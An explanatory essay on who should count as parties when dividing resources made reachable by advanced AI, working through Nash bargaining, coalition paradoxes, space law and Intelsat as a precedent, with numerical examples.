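# Who the parties should be when the long-term future is divided: states, companies, persons or value communities

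## What it means to be a party to dividing the future

Dividing the long-term future means settling who may use the resources that advanced artificial intelligence could bring within reach, on Earth and in space. The subject draws on bargaining theory, space law and the study of AI governance. Interest in it comes from the forecast of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and decades of technological progress happen in a few years. A number of researchers take this forecast seriously. If it came true, states, companies or other groups might negotiate over things that nobody owns today. A party to such a negotiation is an entity whose consent the agreement needs and to which the agreement assigns a share. Countries are the familiar example, but other kinds of entity fit the definition equally well, and the choice among them greatly affects who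 gets what.

### The resources at issue

The economy is the nearest of the resources to be divided. If machines do nearly all the work, income flows to whoever owns the machines, and people who now live on wages need another claim on what the economy produces. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares proposals for spreading that income. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) The proposals differ mainly in who controls the capital. With a sovereign wealth fund, for instance, the government owns the assets and pays out the dividends, so the people who live off the assets don't own them.

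The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow its rivals without using force. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives this as one of two reasons to care about space governance. The other is that almost all the resources anyone will ever be able to use lie outside the solar system.

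Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how much of the universe we could reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, sketch a self-copying payload of about 30 grams that would land on an asteroid, build what it needed from the rock and send out more of its kind. A civilisation that could collect the Sun's output might need only about six hours of it to launch enough of these payloads to start settling the whole reachable universe. The sketch assumes machinery that nobody has yet built.

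There is no physical reason to hurry. Ord estimates that about three galaxies move permanently out of reach with each year of delay, so waiting a million years would lose roughly 0.02 per cent of the galaxies reachable now.

### Why an early division might last

If there is any urgency about dividing the future, it comes from politics. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how an early allocation could become permanent. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to uphold it, keeping copies of the original enforcing system to check that its successors had not drifted. Each country would need to be able to inspect the other's systems, which would require better tools for reading an AI's goals. An allocation could also become permanent without a treaty. If defending a star system is far easier than conquering it, whoever holds one at the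 start can keep it, and later trade only rearranges the initial holdings. A "finders keepers" rule would then favour the groups with the most power when settlement begins, and an auction would favour the richest bidders at the time.

Some agreements are also only possible early. Two rivals who might each win a race have reason to insure one another against losing, but that reason disappears for a rival who has already won. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a case on this basis for allowing some deals before anyone knows the outcome.

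Writers disagree sharply about how much of this to believe. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the idea that today's shareholders will swap their stock for galaxies to a lack of imagination. In *Dos Capital*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares holding a property title against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to showing the sea a deed in crayon. Even the optimists worry about enforcement. Forethought regards resource-sharing deals between major powers as both the most promising early agreements and the hardest to achieve, since no higher authority can make a great power keep its word. Distance makes enforcement harder still, because nobody can punish the seizure of a remote galaxy after the fact. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* therefore takes up a suggestion to put an AI guard aboard every colonising probe. The suggestion comes from the space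 supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation.

The sceptics are right that property rights have often failed to survive much smaller upheavals, but that is a reason to doubt that any division would hold, whoever the parties were. Who signs the agreement hardly matters unless something enforces it, and then a mistake about who should have signed becomes very hard to correct. An expiry date, which Forethought recommends for major new laws and institutions, would help only partly, because a power that has pulled ahead in the meantime can demand better terms when the agreement is renegotiated.

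### Bargaining problems and the Nash solution

Economists call this sort of negotiation a bargaining problem. To state one, someone has to name the parties, list the feasible divisions, and say what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which is called the disagreement point. The disagreement point might be the status quo, a war, or a race that one side wins.

*The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash, proposes choosing the feasible division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. The gains are measured in utility, a number for how much a party values an outcome, not in dollars or galaxies.

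Nash's own example had two boys, Bill and Jack, bartering a handful of belongings without money (Weiss and Helmedag reprint the list). In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill hands over the ball even though he values it at 2 and Jack values it at only 1. If he kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. Handing it over reduces Bill's gain by a seventh but raises Jack's by a quarter, and because the rule maximizes the product, proportional changes are what matter. For the same reason, doubling every number on Bill's list would not change the outcome. This is convenient because there is no agreed way to put two parties' utilities on one scale.

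Forethought applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Suppose each controls 10 units of resources today. If they race, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose also that both value resources by order of magnitude, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. Then each values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement could give them 5,000 each. Because their positions are identical, the Nash solution is the even split.

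If the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and nothing else changes, the race is worth about 1,585 units to the United States and about 6 to China, and the Nash solution moves to roughly 7,850 units against 2,150. Both would still prefer an even split to racing, and on Forethought's numbers this holds until one side's chances pass about 92 per cent. But the Nash solution gives the stronger side more because that side would do better without a deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the general point that the result of any bargain depends on the power of the bargainers and on what would happen without a deal, and that both can change over time.

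The inputs to the calculation were a party's odds, its fallback and its attitude to risk, so nobody can fill in the numbers before deciding who the parties are.

### Party, principal, delegate, beneficiary

"China agreed to the treaty" can refer to many people, and three more terms help to distinguish them. A principal is a person on whose behalf someone else acts. A delegate states preferences and bargains or votes for others, and could be a diplomat, a lawyer or an AI system. A beneficiary is anyone who eventually enjoys a share, whether or not they took part in the bargaining.

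In one hard case, a government signs an agreement in its citizens' name after its foreign ministry conducts the talks. The country receives its share, but a ruling family controls the treasury and spends the money on itself.

The state is the party here, because the agreement requires its consent and assigns it the share. If a coup removed the family, the state would still hold the share. The ministry is the delegate, and the family is the beneficiary, though the agreement doesn't name the family.

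The principals are harder to identify. According to the constitution, they are the citizens. But if the ministry took its instructions from the palace, it represented the family's preferences, and the family were the principals in practice. Citizens might hold out for a larger share, while a family whose main fear is losing the throne might accept a small one in return for a promise that nobody will interfere with its rule. It is easy to confuse a country's interests with its rulers'. Forethought, for example, discusses why China might let the United States lead on AI in exchange for a guaranteed portion of the benefits. One reason it considers is that an outright American victory could end in the dismantling of the Chinese Communist Party. That would be a loss first of all to the country's leaders, and its citizens may or may not see it as one.

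Different actors can also hold these roles without harm to ordinary people. Forethought imagines the United States securing some stars and giving every citizen an equal, sellable "star credit". This credit is a claim, a recognised right to a share of future resources. The citizens are principals and beneficiaries, but none of them is a party to the agreement that secured the stars, and none could have blocked it. If some citizens then sell their credits, the beneficiaries change but the United States remains the party. Other beneficiaries may have no link to the bargaining. Someone who bargains for a moral end, such as reducing animal suffering, helps everyone who shares that concern as if they had made the deal themselves.

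### Membership, weight and internal division

A proposal for dividing the future has to say who the parties are, how much weight each carries, and how each divides its share internally. People often argue about these three questions as if they were one.

A bargaining weight sets how heavily the rule counts a party's gain, and the ordinary Nash solution gives every party the same weight. Equal weights need not produce equal shares. The United States and China had equal weights throughout the example above, yet with the odds at 80 per cent one received more than three times as much as the other. So "one state, one share" could mean that each state has the same weight in a negotiation, or that each receives the same quantity whatever its fallback.

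The United Nations has 193 member states, so dividing 20 billion galaxies evenly among them would give each about 104 million. Dividing the same galaxies by "one person, one share" would give each of the roughly eight billion people alive between two and three. Both formulas name the parties and treat them equally, but neither restricts how a party distributes its share. A state of ten million people would satisfy "one state, one share" equally well by giving each resident about ten galaxies or by keeping all 104 million for a ruling family.

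The same gap exists within a single person's share, though it is easier to overlook. Giving someone a share does not settle whether they may sell it, or leave it to one child and not another. Forethought asks whether holders should be free to create beings that suffer terribly, and how much should be individual property rather than governed collectively. Even a holder with no heirs and no restrictions has to divide the share among competing wants. Two galaxies would provide far more comfort than anyone could want, and Forethought expects most of such wealth to go to whichever of a person's wants is hardest to satisfy fully, which could be a wish to do good or a wish for more monuments than other people have.

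### The candidates

Governments already disagree about who has standing in space, and their positions each suggest a different list of parties. The Space Review describes a dispute over the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space. The United States holds that extracting space resources is compatible with the treaty and needs no comprehensive new framework, which leaves room for private firms. Norway and Austria look to the law of the sea and its "common heritage of mankind", while Ethiopia stresses equality among states.

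The candidates in the wider discussion are states, companies, persons and value communities. States sign treaties and command armies. Companies build the AI systems and own much of the capital, and *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes developing AGI inside corporations whose shareholders come from all over the world. Persons would each consent or refuse for themselves and hold a share in their own name. Value communities are people who want resources used for the same ends, wherever they live and whatever they own. In an example from Forethought, one such community makes the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, and another, which wants to maximize total wellbeing, takes all the other galaxies.

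## How the choice of parties changes every share

Suppose that a hundred people have to agree on how to divide a resource that nobody owns yet. Sixty live in state A, thirty in state B and ten in state C. Each also belongs to one of three value communities, X, Y and Z, and doesn't mind which fellow member holds a share. (Telling value communities apart is hard in practice, but assume here that everyone knows who belongs where.)

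| | State A | State B | State C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Y | 15 | 20 | 4 | 39 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| All | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

There are also two firms. Four members of X own firm 1, and two members of Y own firm 2.

The parties could be the states, the firms, the value communities or the hundred people themselves. Under the Nash solution, X can get 28 per cent or 60 per cent of the resource, depending on who the parties are, how much weight each carries and how each divides its share internally.

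### From weights to shares

The weighted Nash solution raises each party's gain to a power equal to that party's bargaining weight, then multiplies the results together. Anbarci and Sun trace it to a 1972 paper by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

Two assumptions make the problem easy to solve. Utility is linear, so a share twice as large is worth twice as much, and nobody gets anything unless every party agrees. A party's gain is then simply its share. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the task is to find shares x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that add up to 1 and maximise

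w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + … + wₙ ln xₙ

Imagine moving a sliver of the resource from party 1 to party 2. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so the sum loses w₁/x₁ per unit moved and gains w₂/x₂. If those two numbers differed, a transfer in one direction or the other would raise the sum. At the maximum, then, w/x is the same for every party, which makes shares proportional to weights:

xᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

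With equal weights, each of n parties gets a share of 1/n, regardless of its population, wealth or needs. Under these assumptions, whoever chooses the parties also determines their shares.

Equal division also arises outside Nash's method. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, two bargainers choose how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk that talks break down. The bargainer with the bigger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which brings the split to exactly 50-50.

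### The hundred people under seven arrangements

The table shows the percentage of the resource that goes to each community's ends.

| Parties and internal rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, equal weights | 45 | 39 | 16 |
| States, equal weights, each dividing in proportion to its residents | 27.8 | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| States, equal weights, largest community in each decides | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
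| States, weights by population, largest community in each decides | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Firms, equal weights | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Value communities, equal weights | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Value communities, equal weights, after X splits in two | 50 | 25 | 25 |

If the parties are persons, each gets 1 per cent of the resource and each community's share is proportional to its membership. If the three states are equal parties, each gets a third. If each state then divides its third in proportion to its residents, X receives 40/60 of A's third and 5/30 of B's, or 27.8 per cent of the resource. X gets the smallest share despite having the most members, because most of them live in A, the most populous state. A citizen of A gets 0.56 per cent, a citizen of B gets 1.11 and a citizen of C gets 3.33, six times as much as in A. Z benefits because six of its sixteen members live in C.

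If the largest community in each state decides for everyone there, X takes A's share, Y takes B's and Z takes C's. Six people in C then control a third of everything, while the twenty residents of A who belong to Y or Z get nothing for their ends. If just three members of Z moved from C to A, Y would outnumber Z in C by four to three and would hold two-thirds of the resource, leaving Z with none. Dividing the resource equally among the value communities also gives each a third, but then it makes no difference where people live.

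Weighting the states by population undoes the advantage of small states if each state divides its share in proportion to its residents. The split is then 45/39/16, the same as with persons as parties. If the largest community in each state decides how the state's share is used, the same weights give X 60 per cent with 45 per cent of the people. So population weights by themselves don't protect minorities inside a state.

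If the parties are firms, their six owners do all the bargaining. The 41 members of X who own no firm still do well, because the owners of firm 1 want the same things as they do. No member of Z owns a firm, so Z gets nothing. If the parties were the individual owners instead, X would get two-thirds, Y would get one-third, and Z would still get nothing.

### Why merging costs the parties that merge

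When parties have equal weights, two that merge into a bloc get a smaller joint share, though many people would expect a bloc to get better terms than its members could get separately. Three parties get a third each. If two of them bargain as one, each of the two remaining parties gets half, so the pair's joint share falls from two-thirds to a half. Harsanyi described this result in a 1977 book, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox.

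It holds for larger numbers too. If k of n parties merge, their joint share goes from k/n to 1/(n − k + 1), which is smaller unless all n parties join.

In *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, Chae and Heidhues (2001) developed a general solution for groups that bargain as single parties. They found that forming a group never benefits its members when nothing can happen without everyone's agreement. Under their formula, each member's weight is 1 divided by the product of the number of parties and the size of the member's group. If persons 1 and 2 merge and person 3 stays alone, persons 1 and 2 get a quarter each and person 3 gets half.

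Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, proved that several other methods give the same numbers. One of them makes the paradox easier to understand. A lottery picks a group, with every group equally likely, and then picks a member of that group to propose a division. The division takes effect only if everyone else accepts it. Otherwise, the procedure either starts again or ends with no agreement. In the linear case, each person's share of the gains equals their chance of being the proposer. Three separate people each have a one-in-three chance. If persons 1 and 2 merge, there are only two groups, so person 3's chance rises to one half.

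Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga report in *Bargaining and membership* that Chae and Heidhues give a similar explanation of the paradox, in which the merger turns several "rights to talk" into one and outsiders benefit.

Suppose that states A and B federate. The federation and C now get half each, so C gains a sixth of the whole resource without doing anything. If the federation divides its half equally among its ninety citizens, each gets 0.56 per cent of the resource. Citizens of A already had that much, but B's thirty citizens had twice as much, so they bear the whole loss. Z's share rises from 28.3 to 35.6 per cent because its members in C get more.

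The incentive to leave a group is even stronger. In Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's comparison, a member of a group of size c, among p parties, gets 1/(pc) by staying and 1/(p + 1) by leaving to bargain alone. One citizen of A who seceded and won recognition as a fourth party would go from 0.56 per cent of the resource to 25 per cent. Everyone else would have the same incentive, and if all hundred people seceded, each would get 1 per cent, which is more than A's citizens got with three states and less than the citizens of B and C got.

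Splitting a party has the opposite effect to a merger and raises its combined share. If one of n equal parties becomes m parties, its combined share goes from 1/n to m/(n + m − 1). As one of three value communities, X gets a third. It gets 50 per cent if it splits in two, 60 per cent if it splits in three and 83 per cent if it splits in ten. This is cloning, because the number of parties changes while the members and their aims stay the same.

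Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues write in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, an earlier version of the 2007 paper, that the paradox is less of a problem when groups are fixed and members can't leave. Their example is countries made up of local governments, bargaining over greenhouse gas emissions. That is reasonable for existing states in a short negotiation, but it doesn't help much where people are still arguing about which groups should count, because each of them can work out which list of groups would favour their own side.

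The paradox also affects workers deciding whether to form one union or two. In *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, Upmann and Müller (2013) modelled two types of labour under the weighted Nash solution and found that at least one type gains by resisting a joint union.

Yoo and Sethi's *Group Bargaining* models in more detail what happens inside each group, with two countries negotiating a treaty that each must ratify internally. Here too, a group's size had no effect on its total share. A stricter ratification requirement raised the share, presumably because the other side had to satisfy more people. Delegating the bargaining to a smaller committee lowered the share and made the division inside the group more unequal. So even after the list of parties is settled, a state could improve its position by changing its own ratification rules.

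### Counting heads instead of parties

The paradox depends on treating a merged group as a single bargainer. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) drops that assumption. In its model, each group first chooses a member at random to draft a proposal, which needs the other members' approval. A lottery then picks one group's proposal to put to everybody else, and each group's chance is proportional to its size. Joining a group therefore doesn't change a person's chance of making the final proposal. If nothing can happen without everyone's agreement, two people who merge against a third still get two-thirds between them.

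Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* reaches the same result in a different way. Under linear utility, if a group signs a contract to pool its members' proceeds but each member still bargains individually, the shares do not change. Both models suggest that federating is harmless as long as the members keep bargaining separately.

If groups propose in proportion to their size, A, B and C get 60, 30 and 10 per cent, just as they do under population weights. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that in two-party bargaining the weighted Nash solutions are exactly the ones that come from applying equal weights to copies of the parties. Weights and headcounts are interchangeable because two identical parties that each gain x contribute x times x to the product, the same as one party whose gain has an exponent of 2.

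Kalai's result connects how much weight a party should carry with who should be on the list, two questions that people usually argue about separately. A community that fails to win a weight of 2 can get the same outcome by registering as two parties. So if weights are equal, somebody has to decide when two applicants are really one party.

There are also rules in between. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) starts from a consistency requirement and several conditions on how a solution may respond to changes in the problem. (Consistency in this kind of work usually means that if some parties took their shares and left, the rest would have no reason to divide the remainder differently.) Every solution that satisfies these axioms gives a group of c people bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant no less than zero.

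All groups count equally if α is 0 and in proportion to population if α is 1. Setting α at one half gives square-root weights, under which A, B and C would get about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. Merging reduces the members' combined share when α is below 1, leaves it unchanged when α is 1, and increases it when α is above 1. All these values satisfy the axioms, so somebody has to choose α on other grounds, such as fairness or what the parties will accept.

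Weighting parties by headcount can also be manipulated, because a party can gain by recruiting members. Vidal-Puga gives an example with two people who must both agree before they can divide a sum. By symmetry, each gets half. If person 2 forms a group with a third person whose agreement nobody needs, then in his model person 1's share falls to 4/12, person 2's rises to 7/12, and the newcomer gets 1/12. He cites the everyday example of a negotiator who has to check with a spouse, so that the other side must convince two people instead of one. Under population weights, a state could likewise gain by naturalising people who contribute nothing to the deal. Choosing headcounts over equal weights therefore replaces disputes about which groups are distinct with disputes about who belongs to them.

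### When merging pays

The cases so far have been what economists call pure bargaining, in which no group can do anything without everyone's agreement. In most real negotiations, some parties can go ahead without the others.

Suppose that neither A nor B could develop any of the resource alone, but that their federation could develop 60 per cent of it without C. The federation's disagreement point is then 60 per cent. Only the remaining 40 per cent depends on C's consent, and the Nash solution splits it evenly, so the federation gets 80 per cent and C gets 20. As separate parties, each with a disagreement point of zero, A and B would have had 66.7 per cent between them. Federating would give them a larger combined share if together they could develop more than a third of the resource without C.

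Whether partners gain by bargaining as a unit can depend on how well they can work together. Vidal-Puga discusses an example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which two people can secure 1 each on their own and 2.5 together, while a third can secure about 2.7 alone. The method of division is the Owen value, which takes into account what each subgroup could achieve by itself. The two get about 1.22 each if they bargain separately and 1.25 each if they bargain as a unit. But if they have private information and can't rely on each other's reports, they can secure only 2 together, and they get slightly more by bargaining separately (1.135 each) than as a unit (1.125 each). In Vidal-Puga's own model, where the members of a unit keep their right to propose, they get more as a unit in both cases.

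Merging can also help parties that could replace one another. Chae and Heidhues (2003), in *Buyers' alliances for bargaining power*, summarise an argument for this by Horn and Wolinsky. Suppose a project is worth 10 with two suppliers and 8 with only one. If the suppliers bargain separately, each adds only 2, and splitting that evenly with the customer gives each supplier 1. If they merge, the customer must deal with them or abandon the project, so an even split gives them 5 together. Two AI companies able to do the same work for a government would be in the suppliers' position.

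Chae and Heidhues studied buyers who deal with different suppliers in separate markets. When two buyers form an alliance and share the proceeds, each loses half of one deal if a negotiation fails, whereas without the alliance one of them would lose a whole deal. Buyers who dislike risk can therefore bargain harder. This may help explain why small businesses often buy and sell through cooperatives. In the mid-1990s, agricultural cooperatives in the United States did over $100 billion of business a year.

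The popular belief that unity brings strength probably comes from cases like these, where the members can replace one another, share the risk of separate deals or do without the other side. A single treaty that requires every party's signature offers none of these advantages. If the future were divided through many smaller deals, or if a few powers could go ahead without the rest, blocs would do much better.

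### Curved utility

The formula also assumed that a share twice as large is worth twice as much. Without that assumption, parties with equal weights, the same utility curve and the same fallback still get 1/n each, because nothing distinguishes them, but shares need no longer be proportional to weights. For example, if each state's utility from a share x is 1 − e^(−10x), 30 per cent of the resource gives it 95 per cent of its maximum satisfaction. With population weights, A, B and C then get about 41, 35 and 24 per cent instead of 60, 30 and 10, because once A has most of what it wants, enlarging its share further adds little to the product, even with A's large weight.

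But a state with more people will usually want more. Suppose that a state reaches 95 per cent satisfaction when it has half a per cent of the resource per citizen, which is 30 per cent for A, 15 for B and 5 for C. Giving the states equal weights then results in shares of about 56, 32 and 12 per cent, which is close to an equal share for each person. The large advantage that equal weights gave to small states came partly from linear utility, under which ten people want as much as sixty do.

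Linear utility is still the better model for parties whose wants have no limit, such as a value community that wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. These parties also tend to get larger shares than parties that value each additional unit less. In Imai's example, one party has utility x and two have utility √x. The logarithm of √x is half the logarithm of x, so the square root acts as a weight of one half, and the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter.

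If the two parties with square-root utility merge and send one of themselves to bargain, their joint share falls from a half to a third, as the paradox suggests. But Imai found that they can gain by signing a contract under which one member's pay rises with the square of what the group wins. That member's utility then rises in proportion to the group's winnings, so the member bargains harder, and the pair's joint share rises to two-thirds. This is enough to make both members better off, though Imai warns that the one who proposes the contract may take most of the benefit. So with curved utility, a merger can benefit its members even in pure bargaining, provided that they can bind themselves to such a contract and still bargain separately.

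### Unequal fallbacks

A state that could take 40 per cent of the resource by itself would have no reason to accept an equal third. When fallbacks differ and utility is linear, each party first gets its fallback, and the parties divide only the rest according to their weights. Bergantiños and colleagues prove this for their group solution, and it also follows from the ordinary weighted formula.

Suppose that, without an agreement, A would take 40 per cent of the resource, B and C would take 10 per cent each, and conflict would destroy the remaining 40 per cent. If the three states agreed to avoid conflict and split that 40 per cent equally, A would get 53.3 per cent in total, and B and C would get 23.3 per cent each. If each state then divided its share in proportion to its residents, X, Y and Z would get 39.4, 38.2 and 22.3 per cent.

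If the hundred persons are the parties instead, and each citizen's fallback is an equal part of what their state would take, each person gets that fallback plus 0.4 per cent of the total. The communities then get 46.3, 36.3 and 17.4 per cent. Switching from equal states to persons raises X's share by 6.9 percentage points, which is 40 per cent of the 17.2-point rise when there were no fallbacks.

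In this example, the choice of parties affects only the division of what would be lost without an agreement. If failing to agree would destroy nearly everything, the choice determines nearly all of the division. If the strongest states could take 95 per cent between them without a deal, it affects only how the remaining 5 per cent is shared.

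## States as parties

The case for making states the parties is mostly practical. States command armies and control the territory where chip factories, data centres and launch sites stand. International law already recognises their standing to bind themselves by treaty. And if companies, churches or individuals divided the future among themselves, a government that disliked the result could refuse to honour it. These reasons apply fairly well to the United States and China. Tuvalu can sign a treaty as validly as either of them, but it couldn't block a division by refusing to honour it, so these reasons alone don't justify making every state a party.

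### Force and territory

Even a dominant power may need the consent of other states when its plans depend on their territory. In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a global network of communications satellites alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it instead founded Intelsat, an international organisation whose members jointly owned the network. The main reason was that a shared system serving poor countries would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. But the network also needed ground stations abroad, and foreign governments had to build them or let Americans build them.

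With AI, fewer governments have that sort of leverage. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips. According to the essay, every company that can design or make such chips is in one of those two countries or in a state that depends on one of them. Other countries would join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would not be parties to the agreement, but would follow its rules in return for data centres, access to the AI systems and some of the wealth. The essay treats even this as a courtesy, because no other country could do much with AI on its own.

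A list of parties copied from the UN's membership would leave out Taiwan, and Beijing would say that China's share already covered it. But Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so it could disrupt an agreement on AI more than almost any state could.

Governments might also lose control of military force. Under Plan A, once researchers are sure that AI systems reliably do what people intend, perhaps around 2040, those systems take final control of nuclear weapons while humans keep running ordinary policy. The systems would refuse a president's order for an unprovoked launch. A state's arsenal would then no longer be a reason to seek its consent, and its claim to be a party would have to rest on something else.

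### Keeping a treaty

States have a mixed record of keeping long agreements. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. *Introducing Plan A* argues from these cases that a US–China agreement on AI should finish its work within a decade or two. Intelsat did better, lasting from 1964 until its privatisation in 2001, though its members rewrote the terms after nine years.

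A division of galaxies would have to last far longer than any of these. It isn't obvious that another candidate would keep an agreement better than a state, but the power to sign treaties is weaker evidence than it first appears that a state would keep one for that long.

### Standing in space law

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* in space, deals almost entirely with states. Only states can join it, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Outer Space Treaty* lists 116 that have ratified it and 23 that have signed but not ratified it. Companies and individuals legally go to space through a state, because Article VI makes each state answer for what its companies and citizens do there and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and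 its crew.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". A treaty that gave half the galaxies to the United States and half to China would look like appropriation by other means. The two could propose an amendment, but under Article XV it would not take effect for any state until a majority of the treaty's 116 members, or 59 states, had accepted it. Small countries therefore have some legal power over a division of space, but only as long as the great powers choose to stay in the treaty, since Article XVI lets any member leave on a year's notice.

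On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation on space settlement, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (The White House, 2026). It describes outer space as "the province of all humans" and open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens", consistent with American law and the country's international obligations. In *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*, Cowing (2026) reprinted the text and asked what it added to treaties that had covered the same matters for decades.

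Trump's "American Declaration of Freedom in Space" will probably not change much. Novelly (2026), in *Trump calls for outer space "development" on election night*, called it mostly symbolic, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (2026) noted that it came with no funding or instructions. Scott Pace, who was executive secretary of the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told the site that the wording fits the Outer Space Treaty but doesn't make space a global commons in law. In China, 凤凰网's *特朗普单方面宣布把太空开放给美国移民* (2026) used the word "unilaterally" in its headline and reported that Trump told an audience at NASA the aim was to build an "American civilisation" in space.

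The proclamation claims no territory, and Article I already leaves every state free to explore and use space. Settlement could still change a later negotiation, because a country whose citizens already lived on the Moon would have a better disagreement point than one with no settlers there. Article II may not prevent this. Salter (2026) argues in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that a government settlement looks like the "use or occupation" that the treaty forbids, while a privately owned one does not extend any state's sovereignty. If that is right, a state could gain many of the advantages of territory through companies it supervises. The proclamation also promises "American space superiority for all eternity", which would be hard to reconcile with a fixed division between equals.

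### Equal shares, population or contribution

Suppose every state does get a seat. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as many votes as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Assembly votes don't divide property, and most of its resolutions aren't binding, but the future could also be divided into equal shares for each state. The table shows about how many of the 20 billion reachable galaxies each state would receive per citizen under three principles, using rough recent figures for population and economic output.

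| Shares set by | Tuvalu | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality between states | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Population | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Economic output | 1 | 0.5 | 15 |

Dividing the long-term future equally between states would give a citizen of Tuvalu more than 100,000 times as much as a citizen of India. Dividing it in proportion to population would remove that gap, and India would then get about 18 per cent and the United States about 4 per cent.

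Whether the United States would accept 4 per cent under a population formula depends on what it expects otherwise. In Forethought's example of a race between two powers, an even chance of winning was worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 1 per cent, so 4 per cent would be an improvement. An 80 per cent chance was worth about 16 per cent, so a country with those odds would refuse 4 per cent. A population formula is therefore easier to agree on before anyone has a clear lead.

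Economic output is only one measure of contribution. Intelsat's members invested capital in the satellite network and held votes according to how much they used it, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, the European members had 31.4 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

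The choice of measure helped the largest member. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted as usage, and the United States had many such calls because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Countries that agreed to divide the gains from AI by contribution would have similar arguments about whether to count money, chips, electricity or research.

The United States held a majority of the votes but couldn't decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After sixty days without agreement, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply that share, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

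The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get, which included a promise to renegotiate. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and added an assembly in which each country had one vote, an early example of the mixed schemes discussed later. Renegotiation helped the weaker parties in this case, though it can also favour a stronger one.

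Weighting by contribution can also count a strong state's power twice, because that power raises both its fallback and its share of the gains. In the earlier example with fallbacks of 40, 10 and 10 per cent, equal weights gave state A 53.3 per cent of the resource. If each state's weight were instead proportional to what it could secure alone, A would receive two-thirds of the remaining 40 per cent and end up with 66.7 per cent. B and C would get 16.7 per cent each instead of 23.3.

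### Peoples or persons

Small and weak countries need a moral argument for a seat, since they lack the power to insist on one. Rawls (1999) offers one in *The Law of Peoples*, though for what he calls peoples rather than states. In his thought experiment, the original position, representatives choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides whom they represent. Rawls first uses it to find principles for a single society, with representatives of individual citizens. He then applies it to relations between societies, where each representative speaks for a whole people without knowing how large or strong that people is. Since any representative might speak for a country as small as Tuvalu, each has good reason not to let the largest countries write the rules.

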